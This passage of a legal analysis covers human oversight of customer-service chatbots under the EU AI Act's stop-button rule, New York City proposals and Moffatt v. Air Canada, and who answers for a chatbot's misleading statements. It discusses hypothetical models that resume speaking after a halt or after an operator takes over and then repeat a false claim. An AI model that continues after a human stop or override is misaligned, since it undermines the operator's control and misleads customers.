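The AI Act's rules on human oversight are much closer to the idea of a takeover. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and organisations that use the systems must give oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

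An ordinary support bot is not high-risk under the Act, which reserves that category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and for certain regulated products. A hospital chat that only gives arrival times would normally not be high-risk, but it would be if it ranked emergency patients by urgency, and it might be if it qualified as a medical device.

These duties also do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

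Even then, Article 14 will not settle when a stopped system may start again. The EU's machinery rules treat releasing a stop button and restarting the machine as separate steps, but the AI Act has no matching provision. One could argue that a model that resumes after 30 minutes never properly halted, but a company could argue that it did, because the article doesn't specify how long a halt must last.

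| Text | Does it cover an ordinary support bot? | Does it forbid the bot from speaking again after a person joins? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's proposal | Yes, if the city adopts it | Published accounts mention no such ban |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Yes, for most online sales | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | No | No, although it requires a way to stop the system |
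| California's SB 243 | No | No |

Other duties might cover the worst cases. Under New York's draft, a business that promises customer service may not repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant or wrong answers. A bot that kept interrupting an operator could break that rule. A single "Yes, that's fine" would not count as repeated, however dangerous it was. A business might also argue that the rules don't apply once an operator has written half the messages, because technology no longer does "substantially all" of the communicating.

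A short, direct rule could bar automated systems from writing to the user once a person has joined, until a person returns control to them. The rule would need an exception for a fixed notice about who is available, because a total ban would leave users with no response when the operator goes home.

### Answering for what was said

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued. It also linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

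The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed as a result. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

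The decision doesn't bind other courts, but regulators have taken the same view. In September 2026, three New York City agencies jointly stated that a business is responsible for a deceptive claim even if a chatbot generated it. According to Brinsa, the October proposal would extend this idea to every law the consumer department enforces, so that relying on a technology would never be a defence. Businesses that broke the new rules would owe restitution to the customers they harmed, plus $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. The city has already sued CarGurus, a car-shopping site, alleging deception that included a misleading chatbot.

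This reasoning applies only to a company's own bot. According to Gartner, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool, such as ChatGPT, as a company's chatbot for their latest service problem. If an outside tool invents a refund policy, the customer has no obvious claim against the company under *Moffatt*.

If the operator and the model tell a user different things, the company is generally liable for both statements, since employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes at work. It is harder to decide which statement the user could reasonably rely on. *Moffatt* involved a conflict between a chatbot and a web page, but the same reasoning can apply to a shared chat.

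Suppose the furniture shop's model tells a customer that returns are free, and an operator later writes that they cost $80. If she bought the table before the correction, she has a claim much like Moffatt's. If she bought it afterwards, she would struggle to show that she reasonably relied on the model. But if the model resumes and repeats that returns are free before she buys, she could reasonably think that the shop had dropped the fee. The shop could then be liable again despite the operator's correction, so it has a financial reason to keep the model silent even though no law requires it to.

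To defend itself, the shop would have to show what she read and in what order. It would need a record of each message, its sender and the time it reached her, because a record of who was assigned to the chat would not be enough.

The hospital could not rely on the literal truth of "Yes, that's fine" either, since a true statement can still mislead. If the patient skipped her insulin and became ill, a court would probably treat the case as medical negligence and ask whether the hospital had taken reasonable care. The nurse might also have to explain himself to his professional regulator. The model has no money or licence to lose, so the hospital would have to answer for the model's part.
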